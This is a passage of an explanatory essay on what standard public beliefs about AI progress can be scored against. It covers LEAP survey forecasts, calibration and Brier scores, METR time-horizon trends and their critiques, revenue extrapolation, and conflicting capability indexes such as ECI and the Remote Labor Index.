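# What should public beliefs about AI be scored against when experts, forecasters, trends and economic data disagree?

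## What it takes to score a belief about AI

Public beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI) include beliefs about what it can do today and how it will affect jobs, science and daily life a generation from now. Researchers and journalists often grade these beliefs and report that the public underrates AI or has fallen for hype. To do so, they must compare the beliefs with a standard, usually extrapolated trends in AI capability, the median views of experts and skilled forecasters, market prices, or figures on adoption and the economy. These standards often disagree, so a belief can look too cautious by one and about right by another.

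One survey shows the difficulty. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has put the same questions to experts, "superforecasters" and members of the American public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the wave that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, it asked when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

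Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count 339 experts in the first three waves: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute looked for the sort of people policymakers would consult. It chose the 60 superforecasters for their record. Most of them finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that such people stayed accurate two years in a row over hundreds of questions, though these were about geopolitics, not AI. Most of the 1,400 members of the public had already taken part diligently in earlier studies, and the median one spent 29 minutes on each survey. The institute weights their answers to match the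 US population, but these participants are probably more patient than the average person who answers a poll about AI.

These dates don't show which of the three groups is well calibrated. The public's 2037 is seven years too late if the experts' 2030 is right. If the superforecasters' 2028 is right, the public is nine years too late and the experts are two years too late. Each date is also only a midpoint. The median expert gave a 50% probability to 2030 or earlier, which leaves 50% for later or never. Someone whose midpoint is 2037 might still see a one-in-five chance of 2030 or earlier, and events with a one-in-five chance happen often.

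### Calibration and accuracy

Calibration is how well stated probabilities match frequencies. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the things they give a 70% chance happen. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) explains how to check a weather forecaster's calibration by comparing each probability of rain he gives with how often it rained on the days he gave it. For example, it should have rained on about 30% of the days when he put the chance at about 30%. Experienced weather forecasters do rather well on this test. They also find out every day whether it rained, while nobody who forecasts AI gets results that often.

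Calibration alone is a weak test. As Dawid points out, a forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain every day would pass it, but would not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Forecasts therefore need a second test, accuracy, which is how close they come to what happened. The common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

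Suppose a person assigns a 70% probability to each of ten claims about AI. Each claim that comes true adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to her total squared error, and each claim that fails adds 0.7² = 0.49.

| Claims that come true | Sum | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10 × 0.09 = 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 7 of 10 | 7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.10 | 0.21 |
| 4 of 10 | 4 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49 = 3.30 | 0.33 |

When seven are true, her probabilities match the frequencies exactly. When four are true, she looks overconfident and would have scored better by saying 50% every time. When all ten are true, as in the top row, she is poorly calibrated because she should have been more confident, but she gets the best Brier score of the three.

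Brier's own example used ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have had a penalty of 0.21. The actual forecaster's was about 0.10, because he could tell the wet occasions from the dry ones. (These figures are half of Brier's, to match the modern version of the score. He added up the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2.) Overstating confidence makes the expected penalty larger, and Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". Someone who believes a claim at 70% but reports 100% can expect a penalty of 0.30, against 0.21 for reporting 70%.

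Four out of ten is only weak evidence that the person in the example is overconfident. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, calculate that for ten independent events at 0.7, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14, so they regard anything from about 0.5 to 0.9 as consistent with calibration. A calibrated person would get exactly seven right only 27% of the time, and four or fewer about 5% of the time. With a hundred claims, the standard error would fall below 0.05, and forty true would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

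All this assumes that the claims are independent, and beliefs about AI mostly are not. Gelman and colleagues point out that ten presidential elections in fifty states do not amount to 500 separate tests, because errors in different states are correlated. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight once published a calibration check on hundreds of thousands of predictions that came from only a few election years. The problem is likely to be worse with AI. If the whole field moves faster than a person expects, her claims about coding, mathematics and office work will tend to miss in the same direction, so ten claims may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

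A single forecast cannot show calibration, because the event either happens or doesn't, and neither result is a frequency of 70%. *The calibration question* (*The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, 1984) makes a similar argument, treating calibration as a feature of a person's entire body of opinion rather than of an opinion about one event. One forecast does have a Brier score, 0.09 or 0.49 in the example, but that score depends on both judgment and luck. The 1,400 people who answered the question about eight-hour tasks were all forecasting the same event, so there is still only one outcome to learn from. When the milestone arrives, we will learn which median was closest, but not whether any of the groups is well calibrated.

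### From an opinion to a number

Most opinions about AI do not come with a probability. If someone says "AI will do a full day's programming by itself in 2030", 2030 might be the year she thinks most likely, the midpoint of her forecast, or the year by which she would be surprised not to have seen it, and these can be far apart. "AI is overhyped" is even harder to score. It could mean that current systems do less than their makers claim, that share prices are too high, or that the effect on productivity will disappoint, and a person can believe any one of these and reject the rest.

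To score an opinion such as "AI is overhyped", someone has to restate it as an event or a quantity, with a date, a source that will settle it, and a probability. One version would be "There is a 70% chance that AI will assist with less than 10% of US work hours in 2030, according to a survey we agree on now." This is narrower than "overhyped", and the speaker may complain that it misses her point, but it can turn out true or false.

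LEAP uses three formats, as Murphy and colleagues describe. For events, people give probabilities, which the institute scores with the Brier score. For many quantities, they give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, the values they think the truth has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The scoring rule deliberately penalizes an overestimate of the 25th percentile three times as much as an underestimate of the same size, does the reverse at the 75th, and penalizes both equally at the 50th. For single best guesses, the institute squares the error. Under all three rules, people expect their best score when they report what they really think. Calibration also applies to ranges, so for a calibrated person, the true value falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles about half the time.

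Some survey questions cannot be scored. In the same spring wave, the institute asked about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. A somewhat or very positive impact was expected by 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public. No measurement could show that the public's figure is too low, and calling the public too pessimistic on this evidence treats the experts' outlook as a fact.

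Careful drafting reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a forecasting question, are meant to ensure that everyone answers the same question. But Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. They also asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events, then reported the average answer as the chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses this mistake.

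### The present, the near future and the long run

How far anyone can check a belief depends a good deal on what period it is about.

Beliefs about what AI does now can, in principle, be checked today, but the facts used to check them can be rough. When the institute asked about the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, it showed respondents a current figure of 2%. A later version of the underlying study gave a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. Someone who guessed 4% in the summer of 2025 would have looked wrong by a factor of two at first, and right after the revision. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research says in its online guide to checking weather forecasts that errors in the observations can be ignored when they are much smaller than the errors in the forecast. Ignoring them is usually reasonable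 for rain gauges, but less clearly so for the work-hours figure, whose upper estimate is about four times its lower one.

Facts about capability also go out of date quickly. When the spring survey opened, the longest task that any AI model could do with 80% success took a skilled human about an hour and a half. On May 8, while the survey was still open, a new measurement put the figure at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

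Beliefs about the near future can be checked later if the question names a source. The eight-hour question uses METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each AI system relating task length to the system's chance of completing the task. The length at which the curve crosses 80% is the system's 80% time horizon. Once METR reports a horizon of eight hours, the three medians can be scored. METR warns that it may measure a model only some time after release, or skip it, so the recorded date can be later than the real one.

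The institute also asked what the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. The groups nearly agreed, with medians of 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. The May 8 measurement had already passed the public's median. The public's answer of 2037 is therefore rather puzzling, because going from three hours to eight takes fewer than two doublings. Either many respondents expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they did not compare their two answers.

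Other beliefs concern the long run or are too vague to measure. The institute asked whether, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert put the chance of this at 80%, with 2050 as the midpoint if it happens. The institute defines AGI fairly exactly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor, but the panelists' votes would still settle the question. The institute also asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank beside past technologies, and experts on average gave a 24% chance to "technology of the millennium", the level of agriculture. It is hard to imagine a measurement that would prove them wrong. Murphy and colleagues suggest giving more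 weight to the long-run views of people who do well on short-run questions. Researchers have also devised ways to score people against one another's answers when no outcome is available.

### Being right and being reasonable

A belief can turn out wrong and still have been the sensible one to hold. The working group's guide takes a version of this distinction from the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who separated a forecast's consistency (how well it matches the forecaster's best judgment, given what he knew) from its quality (how well it matches what happened).

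Before the 2024 US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver gave each candidate a 50% chance of winning. Critics called this giving up. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) responds that a bookmaker who offers even odds on two evenly matched teams has done his job, because those odds are his best estimate. Silver's forecast earned a Brier score of 0.25. Any partisan who had been sure of the winner scored better, but few people would conclude that the partisan had better judgment.

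The same goes for AI. A respondent in April 2026 saw a current figure of an hour and a half. If she guessed that it would double by December, her guess proved too low within weeks. Whether it was unreasonable depends on what she could have known in April about past rates of growth and upcoming models. Allan Murphy's consistency is too weak a standard for this purpose, because an honest but ignorant opinion meets it. To be reasonable, a person must also have made fair use of the evidence available to them, and a nurse or a bus driver has much less of it than an engineer at an AI company.

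### The outcome and its proxies

A belief about AI should be scored against what actually happens. Until that is known, anyone grading the belief has to use a proxy, such as expert opinion. If the public's median estimate is seven years later than the experts', the two groups disagree, but calling the gap a seven-year error by the public assumes the experts are right.

Most scoring of beliefs about AI relies on four proxies. A capability trend extends past measurements, such as METR's time horizons, into the future. An expert or forecaster median is the middle answer of a group that presumably knows more, or has forecast better, than most people. A market price reflects what people will pay for a bet or a share, and with some assumptions one can convert it into a probability or an expected value. Adoption and economic statistics record how much people and firms use AI and how output and jobs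 change, which can differ a great deal from what the systems can do.

Even the best available proxy can mislead. If METR first reports an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, people who answered 2028 will have been right, but scoring them against the experts' forecast of 2030 would have marked them down.

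## Extrapolating a capability trend

Extrapolating a capability trend relies less on opinion than surveying experts does, and anyone with the data can repeat the calculation. METR's time horizon is probably the most commonly extrapolated trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that commentators have compared METR's chart to Moore's law and to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Unlike the physical quantities in those charts, a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on quite a few choices.

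### From timed tasks to a curve

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled human about a second and the longest about 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, typically about four times per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) For the 29% of tasks without usable human times, it used an expert's estimate.

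Each AI system then attempts each task several times, and a scoring program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the system's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task and p(t) is the chance that the AI system completes it. Fitting the curve gives h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic (S-shaped) in the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from four to eight.

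Setting p to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour when β is 1 and 15 minutes when β is 0.5. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons. Both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, so getting better at very long tasks can flatten an AI system's curve and lower its 80% horizon (Thomas Kwa, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR, 2026).

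The last step is to plot each system's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals:

H(t) = H0 · 2^((t − t0)/d)

H0 is the horizon at some starting date t0, and d is the doubling time. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential growth comes from the data, not the method. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute this growth. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025, but the exponential fitted much better. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it sees no slowdown in the data yet, and tiny differences in the early points would produce very different ceilings.

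A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours, though people often misread it as the time an AI system can work alone. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than humans do. People also misread it as even odds on every two-hour task, when it is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

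### The choice of doubling time

The original study put the doubling time at about seven months. Time Horizon 1.1 gives about 196 days over the whole series, but about 131 days from 2023 on. The previous version gave 165 days for the same period, so new tasks and a new testing setup alone shortened the estimate by a fifth. METR's November 2026 update gives about 3.6 months.

These differences look modest, but they grow as the trends are extended. The table starts from a horizon of five hours, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.5, which led METR's chart at the start of 2026. The last column uses 167 hours because METR counts that as a month of human work.

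| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after two years | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 66 hours | 2.7 years |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 238 hours | 1.8 years |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 508 hours | 1.5 years |

Someone who expects a 100-hour horizon after two years is too optimistic by the first row and much too pessimistic by the third.

The choice among the three rates hardly matters for some questions, such as the LEAP question about 80% success on eight-hour tasks. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings above the measurement of May 8, 2026, so the horizon would reach that length in early October 2026 at the fastest rate and at the end of January 2027 at the slowest. By this standard, the public's answer of 2037 is far too late, but so are the experts' 2030 and, by a smaller margin, the superforecasters' 2028.

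Fitting a trend over a longer period makes it less sensitive to a few unusual models but slower to show a real change. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, and a computer can easily check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

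The shape of the curve is also disputed. One critic fitted four growth curves to METR's data and found that they fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts, although some would fit poorly if the data went back to 2019. There is also a theoretical reason to expect growth faster than exponential. A system that could do any task a human can would have an infinite horizon, so a curve that leads there must eventually rise faster than an exponential. Kwa accepts that argument but says there is little data on how much steeper the curve will get. In the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI timelines, changing only this assumption can move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

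### The November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. On May 8 it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore tested public models on a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take humans far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week when the answers can be checked. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans it tested.

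They did less well on work that called for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which its own staff then scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal does report progress on the evaluation-design task. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar".

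Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success, probably explains the gap. It is easy to apply when a program can check the answer, but much harder for a task like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

So the 3.6-month figure is a doubling time for checkable tasks. METR has too few judgment tasks to predict how quickly models will improve on them. The trend is a fair standard for scoring the belief that AI will soon handle a week of well-specified programming. Scoring the belief that AI will soon run a research group requires another standard, or at least an argument that the two kinds of skill improve together.

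The new tasks also weaken the measurement because most of their human completion times are estimates. METR can hardly avoid this, since timing several experts on each of dozens of week-long tasks would be very expensive, and newer models would be out before the results came in.

### How firm the numbers are

Estimates of a single model's time horizon are very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes on the older set of tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the "true" figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

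Alexander Barry's note for METR (2026), *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, shows that a model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. The standard method gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When Barry altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, that horizon fell to nine hours. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures made the curve slope gently, which raised the estimate at the long end. With the altered data the curve could fall more steeply, and the 80% horizon almost doubled. Barry thinks the selection of tasks matters more than any of these modeling choices. Task selection often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

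Nguyen and Fithian tested the method's central assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, by reanalyzing METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it barely rose between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Their model also predicted results on unseen tasks better than a variant of METR's method did.

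For the strongest systems, the flexible curve and the straight line give nearly the same horizons, so this result barely changes current estimates. It matters more for extrapolation because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, tasks longer than 30 hours may not follow the same line. If difficulty flattens out again somewhere beyond a day, horizons could jump without much change in ability. If it steepens, horizons could stall while the systems keep improving.

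The human times are another weakness, because METR's basic analysis treats them as exact. In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried their uncertainty through the whole analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's times shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

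If METR overstates every human time by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor. Correcting the error shifts the line on the logarithmic chart down without changing its slope, so it doesn't change the doubling time. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, the correction would delay every predicted milestone by about five months. That delay matters much less for a forecast about 2030 than for one about next spring.

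### The case against the graph

All this reassurance depends on the errors being about the same for short and long tasks. Nathan Witkin denies that they are in *Against the METR graph* (2026), based on criticisms of both the tasks and the people who set the human times.

Witkin thinks the tasks are too artificial. A program can score all of them, none involves working with or against others, and few penalize a single mistake. In the original study, no model passed more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, which most resembles real work. He also estimates that about a third of the tasks in the largest group have public solutions, which models may have memorized. METR recruited the people who attempted the tasks mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most could not expect to win. It had about three successful attempts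 per task. On some problems from METR's own code, its engineers were five to 18 times faster than the outsiders it had hired.

He concludes that nobody can learn anything meaningful from the graph. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also call attempts to predict future AI from it "misguided". shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, adds that most of the progress in 2025 was in the one-to-four-hour range, where METR then had just 14 tasks.

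Witkin's best evidence is the speed of METR's engineers, and its effect on the trend can be calculated. If experts were 18 times faster on every task, every milestone would arrive 4.2 doublings later, or about 18 months at the 131-day rate, but the slope would stay the same. Witkin suspects, however, that expertise helps mostly on long tasks. If one-minute tasks really take a minute but "eight-hour" tasks take an expert only one hour, the range between them spans 5.9 doublings rather than 8.9, and the doubling time rises from 131 days to about 198. Errors of this size would noticeably slow the trend but not eliminate it.

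The evidence on whether memorized answers inflate time horizons is mixed. When Barry removed the tasks with public solutions, most 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from almost 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. Barry suspects the horizon dropped because the removed tasks included a handful of optimization problems that happen to suit the model.

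METR concedes many of Witkin's facts. Kwa writes that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and that they were 40 to 100 times shorter when AI systems had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%, which METR's tasks cannot measure. Kwa also mentions a colleague's worry that human times for most of the longer tasks were estimated rather than measured, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent speed-up of 2025. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a similar bias that the public data cannot rule out.

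Kwa still defends the long-run slope, one doubling every six or seven months, and the extrapolation to a one-month horizon in about 2030. This is a narrower claim than the popular reading of the graph. Witkin hasn't shown that the slope is badly wrong, and his advice to ignore the graph seems too strong. But Witkin is right that we can infer little about an ordinary job from a horizon measured in hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons there are far shorter than METR's trend would suggest.

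### One forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026, for example, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, used the trend to predict the best measured horizon at the end of the year. It was then about five hours and had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the recent pace might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. She described the forecast a month later in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

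The formula gives similar numbers. From mid-January to the end of December, five hours grows to 17 at the long-run doubling time of 196 days and to 32 at the recent one of 131 days. Cotra's median lies between the two, so it in effect assumes a growth rate between the long-run and recent trends.

Three weeks after Cotra's prediction, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the estimate literally. She was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

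The horizon has to double about every three and a half months to get from 12 hours in early February to 100 by December 31. That is almost exactly the pace METR reported in November. But Faisal reports that the best models have a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, which matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and is far below 100.

The two figures don't show that the revision went too far, because they refer to different tests. Cotra was forecasting performance on tasks like those in METR's old suite, while the November result comes from a new and harder one. The same model could easily have a shorter horizon on the new tasks than on the old. The old suite can't show whether the revision went too far either, because it had no tasks long enough to distinguish a horizon of 40 hours from one of 100. The question specified a number and a date, but it lacked resolution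 criteria that would still work if the test changed.

Cotra also doubted that the measure would keep its meaning. An hour of debugging can rarely be split among several people, but a project that takes one person a year usually breaks down into pieces of a few weeks each. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and coordinate with one another, they might make steady progress on much larger projects, and their measured horizon would rise sharply. She didn't expect this to work fully, because dividing up a large project well is itself a long task. A trend measured on tasks of up to 30 hours can't show how well it will work.

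### Extrapolation without a cause

A more basic objection is that a trend is no basis for prediction unless someone can explain what drives it and why that will continue. In May 2026, a commenter in an online debate about AI timelines argued that extending a line without a causal explanation was closer to mysticism than to empirical science, using Anthropic's revenue as an example. It had grown 300-fold in three years, from an annual rate of $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026. At that pace, it would reach $9 trillion in 2029 and $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, far more than the whole world's current annual output of about $111 trillion.

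An opponent replied that revenue was growing fast enough to reach a level, perhaps several trillion dollars a year, that would be hard to explain unless AI could do a large share of human work. The opponent added that nobody was proposing to extend the trend forever. Others cited a rule of thumb that a trend of unknown cause should last about as long again as it has lasted so far. By that rule, Anthropic's growth would continue until around 2028 or 2029. The commenter answered that the same rule fails for share prices, and offered to bet that Anthropic's annualized revenue would not reach $125 billion by the end of 2026, the level simple extrapolation predicts.

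Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, 2026 gives more recent revenue figures. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is a twelvefold rise, faster than the average of nearly sevenfold a year used in the commenter's calculation. But quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, so the doubling time lengthened from a little over two months to more than five. If the 47% quarterly pace has held since, annualized revenue will be about $120 billion at the end of December, just short of the figure in the bet.

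An extrapolation that becomes absurd by 2032 may thus be accurate to within a few percent over eight months. The size of the world economy limits revenue, but revenue was still far below that limit in 2026, and the limit had little to do with the slowdown. The commenter's calculation shows that the trend must break at some point but not when, and most beliefs about AI in the next year or two depend on when it breaks.

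A time horizon has no such ceiling, but the resources behind it are limited. METR's curve does not represent those resources or anything else about how AI systems work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, treats horizons as useful summaries of one benchmark and warns against inferring a mechanism from them.

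Knowing what causes a trend at least helps a forecaster predict when it should change. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January data, attributes the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning. Developers had spent little on it until recently, so they could increase spending very quickly. Once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets, spending on it can grow only as fast as those budgets. The analysis therefore predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's 3.6-month doubling time in November shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

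## When capability measures disagree with one another

METR's time horizon is one of several measures of AI capability, and in the autumn of 2026 these measures conflicted on whether progress had sped up. OpenAI's models were improving at text prediction about seven times faster than before. Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers score AI systems, about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind reported no significant change of pace. The belief that AI progress is accelerating would therefore score well against OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures and badly against Google DeepMind's.

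### What the measures count

A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, so that easy tests can rank weak models and hard tests can rank strong ones. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, explains the technique for a similar index of mathematical ability. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

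p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer estimates all three from a large table of results. Two models can then share a scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models took both.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. As with IQ, a rise from 140 to 150 is not necessarily the same gain in ability as a rise from 130 to 140. The scores are also imprecise. Gemini 3 Pro, the leading model at the end of 2025, scores 154 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the average pace of progress between the two reference models, that interval covers more than four months.

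Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen, and lower values are better. Developers first train the model on this task, using a huge quantity of text. If q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of −ln q over all the tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely tokens every time. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training.

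Companies also keep records of how AI performs in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish a delegated task without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varies a lot with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training).

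Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's own index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company attributed the higher score to more computing power and organizational investment.

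*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

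| Measure | Earlier | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the ECI, its own models | Pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times that pace |
| The same comparison, all developers' models | Pace before October 2025 | 1.4 times that pace |
| Log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models | Falling 0.022 a year | Falling 0.156 a year |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks of two to four hours | 23% finished unaided (March) | 46% (October) |
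| Google DeepMind's capability index | Steady rise | No significant speed-up |
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

The bottom row shows the most striking change, but a percentage score moves slowly near 0 and 100 and fastest in the middle. If all the freelance projects were equally hard, the ECI formula would apply to them too, and another gain in ability as large as the one that raised the score from 2.5% to 41.3% would raise it to about 95%. A third would raise it to 99.8%. The index could therefore seem to show progress speeding up and then stalling while ability rose at a constant rate.

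Whether a measure shows progress speeding up can also depend on what it tests. Epoch AI found that the ECI, METR's time horizon and its own mathematics index all sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they improved two to three times faster than other models. A fourth measure, based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not been training for. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest speed-up. Still, the three measures that agree all draw mainly on programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests would be. Their estimates also differ, with Epoch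 AI dating a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in time horizons to October 2024.

### Anthropic's acceleration

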